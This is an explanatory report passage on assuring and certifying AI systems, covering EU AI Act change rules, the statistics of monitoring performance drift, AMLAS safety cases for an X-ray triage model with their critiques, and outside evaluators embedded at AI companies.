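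Planned changes are exempt from a new assessment if the provider defined them during the first one and recorded them in the technical documentation. Suppose a company sells banks a model that estimates whether borrowers will repay, and retrains it every three months. If the company set out the data, method and pass marks in advance, it can keep retraining the model without a new assessment. If it later offers the model for screening job applicants, the model needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed.

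The provider again decides first, and for many stand-alone systems the Act lets it carry out the whole assessment itself. Most medical devices that use AI need assessment by an outside body. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system. A bank that fine-tuned the repayment model in a way its supplier had not planned might therefore have to assess the modified model.

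*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a planned change needs. A provider might write only that it "may retrain the model on new data". If an authority accepted that, almost any retrained version would be exempt. The FDA's three-part plan is a more developed template for what the documentation could contain.

Nobody has experience of the high-risk rules in force yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. A company that follows the published standards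 will be presumed to comply with the rules.

### How quickly monitoring can catch a decline

The EU rule and change plans both depend on someone noticing that the product has changed. Monitoring can also detect a decline in performance when the product is the same but its surroundings have changed.

Suppose a hospital checks 500 of a model's results every day, and the model normally fails on 1 case in 10,000. The hospital then buys new scanners, and failures rise to 1 in 1,000. Over ten days, the hospital checks 5,000 cases and can expect 0.5 failures at the old rate and 5 at the new one.

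Let the alarm go off when there are three or more failures in the ten days. If $\lambda$ is the expected number, the probability of an alarm is approximately

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is about 1.4%, and with $\lambda = 5$ it is about 88%. Other thresholds give a different balance:

| Failures needed for an alarm | False alarm at the old rate | Alarm at the new rate |
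|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 73% |

A false alarm in 1.4% of ten-day periods means roughly one every two years, which most hospitals could tolerate. But the 88% chance of detecting the worse failure rate applies only after 5,000 cases have been checked at that rate. If the hospital handles 5,000 cases a day and checks a random tenth of them, that takes ten days. By then the model will have failed about 50 times, with only about five of those failures among the checked cases.

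Rarer failures take longer to detect. The hospital would need 100 days to notice a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 with the same reliability. Aviation's targets for serious failures are far stricter, so monitoring can't replace evidence gathered before release.

The top levels of MLTRL and the unified scale require monitoring, but a developer could meet that requirement with a fast alarm or a very slow one. A certifier would need to know how many cases are checked, what threshold triggers the alarm and how large a decline must be for the alarm to detect it.

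### When the right answer comes late or never

The calculation assumes that the hospital learns the same day whether the model was right. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. If the hospital's answers took as long, it would have them for only about half the cases from a ten-day period 213 days after that period ended. The expected number of known failures at the new rate would then be 2.5 instead of 5, and the chance of an alarm would be about 46%, although the hospital would have kept using the model for those seven months.

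Some predictions can never be checked against outcomes. If doctors follow up only the patients a model flags, they will discover its false alarms but not most of the cases it missed. A successful warning can also prevent the event it predicted. When a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the record may look the same as after a false alarm.

Hospitals can instead watch for changes in the inputs. At hospital B, the different contrast would be visible in the first day's images, before anyone had a diagnosis. But inputs can change harmlessly, and a model can get worse without an obvious change in its inputs. Specialists can also re-examine a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. This costs money and works only where a specialist can work out the right answer from the available information.

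*AEGIS* explains that the FDA's national database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

### A safety case for the X-ray model

A safety case is the main alternative to giving a product a single maturity level. It sets out a claim that the product is safe for a stated use, the evidence, the argument that connects them, and the conditions the argument depends on. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

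Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York adapted the approach to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published in 2021. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

Take the X-ray model at hospital A, and suppose it moves images with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. The main claim is that patients with a large collapse will not wait dangerously long because of the model. With invented figures, the case might look like this:

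| Stage | What the developer argues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model's safety role follows from the hazards of the whole system | An analysis of the queue shows that at least 95% of large collapses must go to the front |
| 2. Requirements | A model that meets its requirements will fulfil that role | The model must find 95% of large collapses, even on tilted or underexposed images |
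| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images come from hospital A's scanners, and two radiologists labelled each one |
| 4. Learning | The design and training suit the requirements | Records show which models the team tried and how they did in internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept from the developers | It missed 8 of 300 large collapses |
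| 6. Deployment | The installed model still meets them | Its outputs match the tested model's, and the hospital logs errors |

Eight misses in 300 cases is a rate of 2.7%. If the cases are a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the permitted 5%.

The case would also list conditions that void it:

- The hospital uses images from another make of scanner.
- Someone retrains or replaces the model.
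- Radiologists stop reading unflagged images within the usual time.
- The monitoring alarm goes off.

At hospital B the first condition fails as soon as the model is installed. The developer would have to collect new data and repeat the verification, but could keep the analysis of the queue if radiologists there work in the same way. A readiness level doesn't show which evidence is still valid. But the safety case works only if someone listed the scanners as a condition.

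### Confirmation bias, cost and comparison

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She adds that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one without examining whether safety cases work.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Their mistake resembles relying on a level 9 rating, and using a safety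 case did not prevent it.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter, easier to understand and focused on risk. Leveson recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby similarly ask developers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons each claim might be false.

For the X-ray model, one defeater is that many of the test patients may already have had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, so the model might be recognising the tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures* (Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of problem in a model that had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need the warning. An independent reviewer with medical knowledge would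 be more likely to think of this problem than the team that built the model.

Safety cases are also expensive, since specialists have to write and review them, and every update may affect several parts. A well-organised case shows which parts an update affects, as at hospital B, so the developer doesn't have to start again. This saves less work for a general-purpose language model, because one round of fine-tuning can alter its behaviour in many areas.

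Finally, two safety cases can rest on different arguments, so a buyer can't rank products by them as easily as by a number. AMLAS helps a little by giving every case the same six stages. A certifier needs a ranking less than a buyer does, because she decides whether one product is acceptable for one use. A single number would also hide any differences in what the products' developers have shown and under what conditions.

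### Outside assessors at AI companies

Some developers of general-purpose models have begun to let outsiders follow the work continuously. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

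In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Continuing access lets assessors see new versions, internal uses and incidents as they arise, which addresses a weakness of pre-release tests. But the assessments don't certify the models, because no authority has set requirements that the models must meet and no formal approval depends on the findings. A bank examiner usually works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR has no legal power to stop a release.
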